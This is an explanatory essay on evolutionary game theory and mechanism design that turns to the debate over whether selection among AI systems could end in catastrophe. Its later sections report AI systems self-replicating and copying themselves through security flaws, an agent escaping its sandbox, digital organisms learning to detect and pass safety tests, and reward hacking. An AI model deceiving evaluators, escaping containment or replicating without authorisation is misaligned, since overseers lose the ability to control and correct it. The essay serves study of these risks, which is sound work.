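# Designing incentives for evolving populations to secure collective benefit and avoid catastrophe

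## Population games, evolutionary dynamics and mechanism design

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members interact repeatedly and in which more successful behaviour tends to spread. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Designing incentives for an evolving population draws on both. A designer, such as a government, standards body or network operator, sets payments, penalties or permissions without taking part in the game. The population, which may consist of people, firms, animals or computer programs, adapts gradually. The designer wants it to reach and stay in a state that is good for the group.

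A population left to itself may not secure collective benefit. Commuters who each choose the route that suits them best can jam the road for everyone, and an industry can keep using a poor technology because no firm gains by switching alone. Some writers argue that the same process could end in human extinction or a comparable loss. Judging that argument and the proposed remedies requires a little mathematics and a few terms, which are easiest to learn from games with two strategies.

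### From rational players to shares of a population

A Nash equilibrium, the central idea of ordinary game theory, is a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Theorists have usually defended it as a prediction by assuming that players know the game, foresee one another's choices and pick the best reply. These assumptions may be reasonable for two firms bargaining over a contract, but they are much harder to accept for a large population, as William Sandholm (2004) observed in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*.

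Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players reason much about their choices, and it began in biology, where they often can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the approach to Ronald Fisher, who explained in 1930 why males and females are about equally common even in species where most males never mate. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female can, so parents do better to have sons. When males outnumber females, the reverse holds. The success of a trait thus depends on how common it already is. John Maynard Smith and George Price built a theory of animal conflict on this idea in 1973, and Taylor and Jonker added equations for how the frequencies of strategies change over time in 1978. Economists later adopted the theory. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) shows that it can apply to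 people because the same equation describes both natural selection among creatures with fixed habits and imitation among people who can change theirs.

In a population game each agent uses one of a few strategies. The population state is the list of shares using each strategy, and a strategy's payoff is what it earns at that state. The model also needs a revision rule, which fixes how agents change their minds. Suppose that an agent now and then observes another at random and, if the other earns more, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. (Other rules are possible, such as a noisy choice of the best strategy, and they can lead elsewhere.)

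Let *x* be the share of the population using strategy 1, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the payoffs of the two strategies. When strategy 1 earns more, it gains a user each time someone using strategy 2, a share 1 − *x* of the population, happens to observe someone using strategy 1, which has probability *x*, and then copies, at a rate *r*₁ − *r*₂. When strategy 1 earns less, the traffic runs the other way at the corresponding rate. Both cases give

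d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. With any number of strategies, each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The two-strategy equation is a special case, because the average is then *xr*₁ + (1 − *x*)*r*₂, and *r*₁ minus this average is (1 − *x*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂). Because strategies spread by copying, one that nobody uses cannot return by itself.

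### The three cases

Suppose now that agents meet in random pairs. A user of strategy 1 earns *a* against another user of 1 and *b* against a user of 2. A user of strategy 2 earns *c* against a user of 1 and *d* against another user of 2. Averaging over meetings and subtracting,

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*a* − *c*)*x* + (*b* − *d*)(1 − *x*).

Strategy 1 has an advantage of *b* − *d* when hardly anyone uses it and *a* − *c* when nearly everyone does. The expression changes linearly from the first value to the second as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so the signs of these two values determine how the population evolves. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, sort the possibilities into three classes.

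If both advantages are positive, strategy 1 earns more at every state, so it dominates and takes over from any starting point where somebody uses it. If both are negative, strategy 2 takes over in the same way.

If strategy 1 does worse when rare and better when common, the population has two rival stable states. The line crosses zero at

*x*\* = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*),

and strategy 1 shrinks below that share and grows above it. Everyone ends up doing the same thing, and the starting point decides which thing. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

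In the remaining case, strategy 1 does better than the other strategy when rare and worse when common. The crossing point has the same formula, but the population now moves towards it from both sides and settles at a mixture. The usual example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either displays or escalates to a fight. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4, the population settles where half of the animals escalate, because escalating does worse than displaying when more than half do it.

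An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a population moves towards from all nearby starting points. Its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. An equilibrium need not be an attractor. In a coordination game, the crossing point *x*\* is a Nash equilibrium because both strategies earn the same there, but the slightest disturbance sends the population away from it.

Maynard Smith's notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy was an attempt to capture this resistance to disturbance without specifying any dynamics. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rival earns more against it than it earns against itself, and if it earns more against any rival that ties with it on this first condition than that rival earns against itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for the second condition with a game in which two users of strategy 1 earn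 2 each and every other pairing earns 1 each. A population of strategy 2 users is in equilibrium, because a lone deviant earns the same as everyone else. But once two deviants can meet, they earn more than everyone else, and their strategy spreads. In games with two strategies and random pairs, the evolutionarily stable states are exactly the ones that attract. With more strategies, every evolutionarily stable state still attracts under the replicator equation, but some attracting states are not evolutionarily stable.

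### The two-standards game

We use a small coordination game as the running example. Each member of a population chooses between two technical standards, A and B. When two users of A meet, they earn 2 each; two users of B earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Everybody would be better off if everybody used A.

Let *x* be the share of A. A user of A meets another with probability *x* and so earns 2*x* on average. A user of B earns 1 − *x*. The difference is 3*x* − 1, and the replicator equation becomes

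d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 1).

The first two factors are positive whenever both standards are in use, so the sign of the last one determines whether A's share rises or falls. Above one third, the share rises until everyone uses A, and below one third it falls until A dies out. At 40 per cent the share is growing at a rate of 0.048 per unit of time, and at 30 per cent it is falling at 0.021. Siththaranjan and Tomlin, in *Social Planning with the Replicator Dynamics*, use the same payoffs as an example but print *x*² where the derivation gives *x*. The error doesn't affect the threshold or the end states, but the extra factor would make A die out far too slowly once its share is small.

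The all-B state is a lock-in. Its payoff is half that of all-A, but it persists because a single user who switches to A has nobody to connect with and gets 0 instead of 1. The population's average payoff is 3*x*² − 2*x* + 1, which is 1 when nobody uses A, falls to two thirds when a third of the population does, and returns to 1 only when two thirds do. The average payoff therefore falls before it rises as a population moves from B to A, and it is lowest exactly at the threshold, where the incentive to switch is zero.

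The better standard has the larger basin in this example only because of the payoffs chosen. A better state is not always easier for a population to reach. In the stag hunt, another coordination game, a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner's help to catch a stag. If a hare is worth 3 and a share in a stag 4, stag hunting spreads only when more than three quarters of the population already hunts stag.

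### The prisoner's dilemma

Unlike a coordination game, the prisoner's dilemma has no good attractor to aim for. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0.

With *x* now the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 2*x* on average and a defector earns 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 2*x* + 1. Defectors are ahead by exactly 1 whatever the others do, and so

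d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*).

Cooperation declines from every mixed starting point, even one where 99 per cent of the population cooperates. The average payoff is 1 + *x*, where *x* is the share of cooperators, so it falls steadily from near 2 towards 1 as agents copy their more successful neighbours. Each agent who switches to defection gains by it but lowers the population's average payoff. All-defect is the only attractor, and every member is worse off there than if all cooperated.

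In the two-standards game, a designer can stop paying the subsidy once A's share exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperation will fall again when the subsidy ends, even from 90 per cent, unless the game itself has changed.

With three or more strategies, a population may never settle. In standard rock-paper-scissors, where the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat, the strategies' shares under the replicator equation cycle in closed loops around the equal mixture, which is the only equilibrium. Sandholm also describes a game with four strategies in which a family of revision rules leads most populations to an attractor far from the single equilibrium, and another in which the replicator equation produces chaos. No evolutionary dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, so a designer who knows only the equilibria of a complicated game does not yet know where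 the population will go.

### Classical mechanism design

Mechanism design developed around a different problem, private information. Participants know things the designer does not, chiefly what they want and how much, and may gain by misreporting them. In the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 1960 formulation, a mechanism is a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Auctions and votes are examples.

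The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), on the prize shared by Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, illustrates this with the sale of a piano. The seller and buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both bid honestly, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the piano more than the seller did. But the seller does better by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to them, and the buyer by offering a little less. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium the piano is sold only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism with voluntary participation can do better on average.

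Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best policy. The revelation principle, which several economists proved in the 1970s, states that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some mechanism with honest reports can achieve too. This makes incentive-compatible mechanisms the natural ones to search. To prove the principle, we construct a new mechanism that asks agents for their private information directly, then applies the strategies they used to choose their messages in the old one. An agent who would gain by lying to the new mechanism would have gained by sending a different message in the old one, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

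The best-known device of this kind is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which makes honest reporting each person's best choice whatever the others report. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes a version for public projects. Each person reports what a bridge would be worth to them, and the community builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the sum of everyone else's reports. If the bridge costs 100 and three neighbours value it at 50, 40 and 30, they pay 30, 20 and 10. Nobody's own report affects their own fee, so understating it saves no money and risks losing the bridge. Each neighbour gains 20, the surplus of the whole project, and so wants the bridge built exactly when its total value exceeds its cost. The drawback is that the fees generally do not match the cost; here they raise only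 60 of the 100 needed.

The revelation principle guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out bad ones, and this gap matters more for evolving populations. Auctions like the one for the piano tend to have many equilibria, some with hardly any trade. Maskin gave the first general answer in 1977, with conditions under which a designer can make every equilibrium good. But his theory assumes that the participants will find an equilibrium and play it.

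### When the agents adapt

In an evolving population, observed behaviour takes the place of the messages, and nobody computes an equilibrium. Sandholm noted in his 2004 paper that even a planner who knew everyone's preferences, and so could set prices that made efficient behaviour an equilibrium, would not know whether the agents would play it. In the two-standards game, all-A is already an equilibrium and no state is better, so a designer who required only that a good equilibrium exist would change nothing, even though a population with A at 30 per cent would drift to all-B.

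The adaptive designer must also ensure that the population reaches the desired state. That state must be an attractor under the incentives, and if the incentives are to end, it must remain an attractor without them. The population must either start in the state's basin of attraction or be moved into it. *Agentic Markets* (2025) raises the same concern about markets of learning programs. It argues that these programs lack the information about others' costs and values needed to derive an equilibrium, so they may not reach one even if it exists.

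There is less agreement on how much to demand of a mechanism. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) add "dynamic stability" to the classical requirements, such as voluntary participation and payments that sum to zero. By this they mean that the manager supplies a procedure by which the agents can learn their equilibrium strategies. Sandholm sets a stronger requirement, that efficient states attract the population from every starting point, under any of a broad class of revision rules. He achieves this in some games by using prices that track each choice's current effect on others. The weaker requirement is reasonable where the designer also writes the agents' software, but a guarantee tied to one procedure is worth little when the agents are people, who have their own ways of learning.

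In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) assume that people shift towards actions that would have given them higher payoffs in the past, a simple and plausible habit. Earlier results show that this habit leads to correlated equilibrium, a looser condition than Nash equilibrium that allows players' choices to be linked. Their mechanism therefore has only one correlated equilibrium, which produces the outcome the designer wants. In simulations, a buyer and a seller who followed the habit converged on that outcome without knowing each other's preferences. The simulations involved only two traders, not a population, but the mechanism is designed around a specific learning process rather than relying on players to learn the equilibrium afterwards.

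Payments also matter while the population is still adjusting. A classical designer can check whether the budget balances in equilibrium. Siththaranjan and Tomlin require it to balance at every moment of the adjustment, because a temporary surplus is money taken from the agents and a temporary deficit forces the planner to borrow. They also want the population to converge to its target at an exponential rate, and they prove that a planner who knows the game's payoffs can meet both requirements for any target in which every strategy keeps some users. The planner can choose the rate, but faster convergence can require larger payments, which is a drawback where transfers are costly.

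## The argument that badly designed evolving populations can end in catastrophe

A population stuck with the worse of two technical standards earns half of what it could, but it survives and may switch later. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been worth, would be far worse. The argument that an evolving population could cause one rests on four claims:

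1. The population contains variety, its members pass on their traits, and some traits spread faster than others.
2. The traits that spread fastest harm people, or harm the population itself.
3. The harm can grow until it is worldwide and nobody can reverse it.
4. People can change which traits spread by changing what makes them successful.

Together, the first three claims imply that disaster will follow unless somebody intervenes, and the fourth is that intervention can work. Most participants in the debate accept the first and fourth claims but disagree about which traits selection favours and how much damage could result.

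### Values that competition could remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a very general version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that love, humour, play and art exist because they, or the capacities behind them, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If conditions change and these things become a handicap, selection may remove them. Evolution therefore need not tend towards more complex and more valuable forms of life, as people often assume it does.

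Bostrom describes two ways this might happen, both in a future where minds run as software that can copy and edit itself. In one, minds save effort by handing over more and more of their mental work to standardised modules. Those that hand over the most do best, until the economy consists of intelligent, efficient components with no conscious being among them. In the other, the agents remain conscious but the successful ones do nothing except work. Bostrom calls agents that still spend time on friendship, art or play "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, and he worries that agents without such interests would outgrow them.

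Even a small handicap in growth can reduce a group to a tiny share of the total. Suppose two groups start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year while the other spends some of its income on enjoyment and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years the second group's share has fallen from a half to less than 1 per cent, although the group is about 20,000 times larger than it was at the start. Evolutionary models usually track shares, but a falling share is not a loss by itself. Bostrom's scenario becomes a catastrophe only if the groups compete for something that cannot grow with them, such as land or energy, or if the larger group can take what the smaller one owns. Over 500 years of growth, the groups seem likely to reach some such limit on resources.

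Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares a similar prospect to Spiegelman's monster. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and kept transferring samples to fresh tubes. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. The surviving strands were less than a fifth as long as the original. Sotala expects technology to loosen the constraints on human bodies and minds in the same way, and he expects people who discard what has become unnecessary to outcompete those who don't.

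People, unlike RNA, can see such a process coming and agree to stop it. Bostrom accepted this but thought the agreement would have to cover everyone, because anyone who held back while others did not would fall behind. He argued that under some conditions only a single global authority could stop the process.

The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn finds the same pattern in present-day institutions. In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), he uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward a person, firm or state for behaviour that harms the whole. In an arms race, a state that builds new weapons gains an advantage over a rival that does not. Once both have built them, neither is safer and a war would kill more people. The incentives resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma, except that the outcome when both sides defect keeps getting worse as weapons accumulate. Rönn applies the same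 analysis to the race to develop AI and proposes markets in reputation as a remedy.

Natural selection explains arms races less well than it explains Spiegelman's monster. Few states have nuclear weapons, states seldom die out, and their leaders consider what rivals will do when choosing weapons. A theory of deliberate bargaining may fit better, and it explains why rivals sometimes sign treaties. The evolutionary account is more convincing where many competitors copy success quickly and nobody oversees the result, which is one reason the recent debate has focused on AI.

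### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three. Developers and users give them different goals and abilities. New versions reuse the code, data and designs of old ones, and rivals imitate what sells. Systems that people find useful attract more users and imitators. An AI does not have to reproduce itself, since resemblance between successive versions is enough.

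These conditions establish that selection occurs, but not which traits it favours. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, separates the two questions. Let *z* measure a trait, such as how readily a system deceives its users, and let *w* be the number of successors the system leaves. From one generation to the next, the average value of the trait changes by

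Δ*z̄* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*,

where a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The term E(*w*Δ*z*) covers whatever changes between a system and its successors, for instance because developers retrain them.

Suppose that half of all systems are deceptive, and that these leave 1.1 successors each while honest ones leave 1. In the next generation, 52.4 per cent will be deceptive. If developers also find and correct one in ten of the deceptive successors, the share falls to 47.1 per cent. Selection still favours deception, but correction outweighs it. So whether AI becomes more dangerous depends on how much advantage harmful traits confer and how much people correct between versions.

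Hendrycks expects the advantage to be large, partly because agents with fewer constraints have more options. An AI agent that a firm tells only not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told not to break it can, and more. A system that its operator relies on for daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to be kept running than one the operator can do without. Competition leads companies and armies to adopt the most effective agents and to remove human checks that slow them down.

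Hendrycks also argues that the forces that sustain altruism in nature would give people little protection from advanced AI. Animals help their relatives and others who may return the favour, but AI systems would not be our relatives and might eventually need nothing from us.

Hendrycks's argument from extra options applies much more when an agent's willingness to break rules is hidden than when it is visible. An agent that breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty will earn at least as much as one that never breaks it, provided that nobody can tell the two apart beforehand. If buyers or inspectors can detect this willingness and reject agents that have it, it becomes a handicap.

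Hendrycks also defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a worker's job will often fit this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts AI as selfish when it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. Selection plausibly favours selfishness in this sense, because useful products sell. Showing that it also favours systems that deceive people and seek power requires a further argument.

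In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors in systems of many AI agents, along with others such as network effects and commitment problems. Competition may favour agents disposed to conflict, and agents may pick up undesirable dispositions from the human data they learn from. As a risk factor, selection makes other failures more likely but need not lead to catastrophe on its own. This more modest claim is easier to defend than Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

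### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, restated the argument with more biology in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which success in an open environment determines which systems reproduce and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

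Much of the evidence offered for this argument comes from digital evolution, in which researchers let computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The biologist Tom Ray built one of the best-known systems, Tierra, in 1990. *The artificial life lesson* describes it as a virtual machine with about thirty instructions. Ray started with a short program that could copy itself, and its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray had not written any of this behaviour into the programs, and none of them had anything resembling intelligence.

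AI might therefore become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* (2021) argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could also do serious harm, particularly if many of them cooperated.

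Tierra supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that unguided competition between self-copying programs can produce parasites, but those programs exploited one another and had no contact with anything outside their virtual machine. The claim that people are in danger also depends on the premise that AI systems and people need some of the same resources. The authors believe that an efficient self-replicating system would therefore sooner or later divert what people need to survive.

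Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control can backfire, as when antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and a hundred of them carry a change that makes them harder to find. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and every survivor leaves three descendants before the next clean-up. After four rounds about 500 copies remain, nearly all of them evasive. By the twenty-third round there are more than a million again, and each clean-up removes only about half of them.

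The authors conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". In the example, slightly less than complete control would be enough, because a clean-up that removed more than two-thirds of even the most evasive copies would shrink the population faster than it could regrow. For much the same reason, vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody. But nobody knows in advance how evasive the most evasive variant will be, so aiming for less than complete control is risky.

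They think even breeding AI may go wrong. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as coat colour and milk yield, which have little effect on whether people can control the animals. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people have controlled other species largely by being cleverer than them. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because a system can pass on what it has learned. An article in Stuff South Africa describes another shortcut the authors consider possible, in which a language model predicts which functions it needs in order to replicate, then finds code for them and adds it to itself.

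Besides controlling replication, Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. They suggest that without these measures, evolvable AI could cause a new "major transition", a change in the kind of thing that evolves, comparable to the origin of multicellular life.

### Domesticated and feral AI

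The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, had already objected to Hendrycks's version of the argument. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs inherit differences in temperament, and breeders have often let only the gentle ones reproduce, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness from what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

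Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is still domesticated. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. But they conclude that domesticated AI can be dangerous too, because the result depends on what the breeders want. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have produced dogs that endanger even their owners.

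A clever AI might notice which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to deceive people for its own benefit, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. If evolution were the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is less reassuring if training produces some selfishness by another route. Boudry and Friederich grant that their argument does not rule out such a catastrophe.

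Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, uses chess computers to answer the worry that breeding for intelligence erodes control. Developers have improved them for decades, and no grandmaster can now beat them, yet they are no harder to control. Greater ability clearly need not make a system try to escape. But a chess program only chooses chess moves. Developers now select AI agents for skill at writing software and completing long tasks on real computers, and the same skills would help a system copy itself or get around a restriction.

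### Does a market select blindly?

Many people can act as breeders of AI, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to animal husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attack.

Boudry answers that domestication has usually had no central programme. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the crops and breeds of the Middle Ages. The breeds diverged because their breeders' preferences differed, and a variety of selectors may likewise make AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type. Boudry counts a criminal who breeds AI for attack as a breeder too, and attributes the harm to that person's intentions.

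Competition does not always erode safety either. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces. They credit these improvements to safety-conscious customers, regulation and liability. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate because its uses are so varied and its workings so opaque.

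Much of this dispute is about a word. A market does not select blindly as Tierra did, because each buyer has a purpose, but no buyer chooses the overall result. The argument about catastrophe depends more on whether the people doing the selecting also bear the harm. Airline passengers die in air crashes, so they favour safe airlines, but car buyers often choose heavy vehicles that protect the people inside and endanger everyone else on the road. Competition can likewise make AI safer for its users while leaving other people exposed, unless law or liability makes it profitable to protect them. Lo and Zhao have modelled when selection keeps AI systems useful to people.

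### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing in the wild without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. They disagree about how close such systems are. Müller and colleagues think that some current techniques are approaching the ecosystem scenario, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, which are programming tasks, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it has descendants, which would make the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeding programme.

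Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary that the same journal published in July 2026 with the authors' reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. The authors say this behaviour did not evolve but allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

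*Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds**, offer a way to make the question more precise. They would assess five properties of an AI system together with its surrounding software:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next;
- whether something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
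- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls determine which variants spread;
- whether it has access to an environment such as the internet or cloud computing.

The experiments in the reply demonstrate replication and access. The clearest evidence of an ecosystem would be a population of AI systems at large in which useful changes accumulate over many generations, and neither Müller and colleagues nor their critics describe one.

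In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives a further reason to think the danger is remote. Evolved animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas an AI system has narrow goals that people have programmed, and a language model does nothing without a request. Readers of the essay objected that agents now pursue tasks for increasingly long periods. One cited an agent system running OpenAI models that broke out of its sandbox and into the AI company Hugging Face. An AI can evidently escape its sandbox without any drive to survive, but to evolve outside, it would still need to reproduce there and pass on differences that affect its spread.

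The original paper asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry considers the comparison overblown, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had adapted to infecting hosts over a very long time, while AI has spent its whole history under human control. The authors reply that they meant that people had known how new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited the risk. Boudry's point does suggest that an escaped AI might begin with few adaptations to life in the wild, but it would not have to evolve skills in coding and computer security from scratch, because developers already train AI in them.

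The two sides also disagree about how to act under such uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that precaution can also harm people. He writes that Denmark, Britain and other countries suspended a COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. The disagreement matters for more restrictive measures, such as central control over every copy of a model, which would also hinder ordinary research and harmless uses. It matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, which both sides support.

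### From local damage to permanent loss

A self-replicating AI that escaped would not necessarily cause an existential catastrophe. Boudry compares such an AI to a computer virus. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and some viruses alter their own code, but none has infected every computer. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI. In his view, only a system that improved itself extremely fast could win permanently before anyone had time to respond.

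The comparison with parasites depends on their need for a host. A parasite that can live in only one species will die out with it, but a parasite with other hosts can survive the loss of one. The chytrid fungus, which infects many kinds of amphibian, has helped to drive dozens of species extinct. If advanced AI stops depending on people, as Hendrycks expects, it would be more like the fungus. Boudry's proposed defence also relies on AI that people have bred successfully, so it offers less protection if that breeding has also failed.

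A permanent loss can also begin slowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes AI becoming so embedded in society that people cannot reverse its influence. This resembles the lock-in of the two-standards game, because a country that alone withdrew AI from its banks and armed forces would be at a serious disadvantage while its rivals kept using it. A coordinated switch can end an ordinary lock-in, but this one would become permanent if the AI systems could prevent the switch or if people could no longer manage without them. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. The case for worldwide, irreversible harm consists mainly of analogies and scenarios, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

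### Absent design and faulty design

Most of this debate concerns populations that nobody is steering, but a population can also go wrong because somebody steers it badly. Joel Lehman and colleagues describe an early case from digital evolution in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). Charles Ofria, one of the creators of the Avida system, wanted to prevent its digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The software tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to climb. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop replicating when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that replicated faster only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

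The Avida result weakens one of Boudry's replies. Boudry argues that a Darwinian case of deception would require heritable deceptiveness to outcompete honesty over many generations, and that AI companies instead select against deception by retraining their models. In Avida, deceptive behaviour won in this way under rules that a person had set. Ofria was trying to select against fast replication, but the software could delete only the fast replicators that its test detected, just as AI companies can correct only the deception they find.

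AI researchers later coined terms such as "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for failures of this kind. *The artificial life lesson* complains that they almost never mentioned the field that had been documenting the problem for thirty years.

People will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by what they do, without understanding how they work. Müller and colleagues warn in their reply that this makes rare failures hard to find. By a statistical rule of thumb, a system that passes *n* independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that fewer than one use in a million ends in disaster would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, and this holds only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

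Boudry answers that breeders have always judged plants and animals by outward traits, without understanding their genes. But breeders have also had accidents, such as the cultivated potatoes Boudry and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer can discard a bad potato variety after it has made a few people ill, but a flaw in a widely used AI model would be present in every copy at once.

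The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which an agent and its evaluator improve together, so the test gets harder as the agent gets better. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student on the team, explains the trouble with a fixed test: "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it." A changing test can keep progress from stalling, but it gives people less direct control over what they are selecting for. Boudry calls the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeding programme because people set its benchmarks, but that reason would apply less clearly to a system whose evaluator also evolves.

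Müller and colleagues mainly recommend central control over reproduction, which addresses a lack of design. But if the controller selects by a bad measure, the mistake spreads through the whole population, whereas independent breeders with different tests might have caught it. Rana and Singh propose rules that would help with both missing and bad design. The rules would forbid AI agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. An investigator who found a flaw in one system could then trace which others had inherited it.

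## Modelling the population and finding where it is heading

Much of the debate about evolving AI relies on analogies with parasites, dogs and viruses. A designer who can specify the agents' options and the payoff of each can use a model instead. The designer lists the strategies, writes the payoff of each as a function of the population state, and chooses a revision rule. Together these give equations for how the state changes. The designer then finds the attractors and their basins, and marks any attractor that would be a catastrophe.

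The payoffs need not come from meetings in pairs. In a commuting model that Sandholm describes, each strategy is a route, and its payoff is minus the total delay on its roads. The delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it, including drivers on other routes that share it.

The revision rule fixes the rate *ρ*ᵢⱼ at which a user of strategy *i* switches to strategy *j*, given the current payoffs and shares. In a large population the share of strategy *i* then changes by

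d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*ρ*ⱼᵢ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *ρ*ᵢⱼ,

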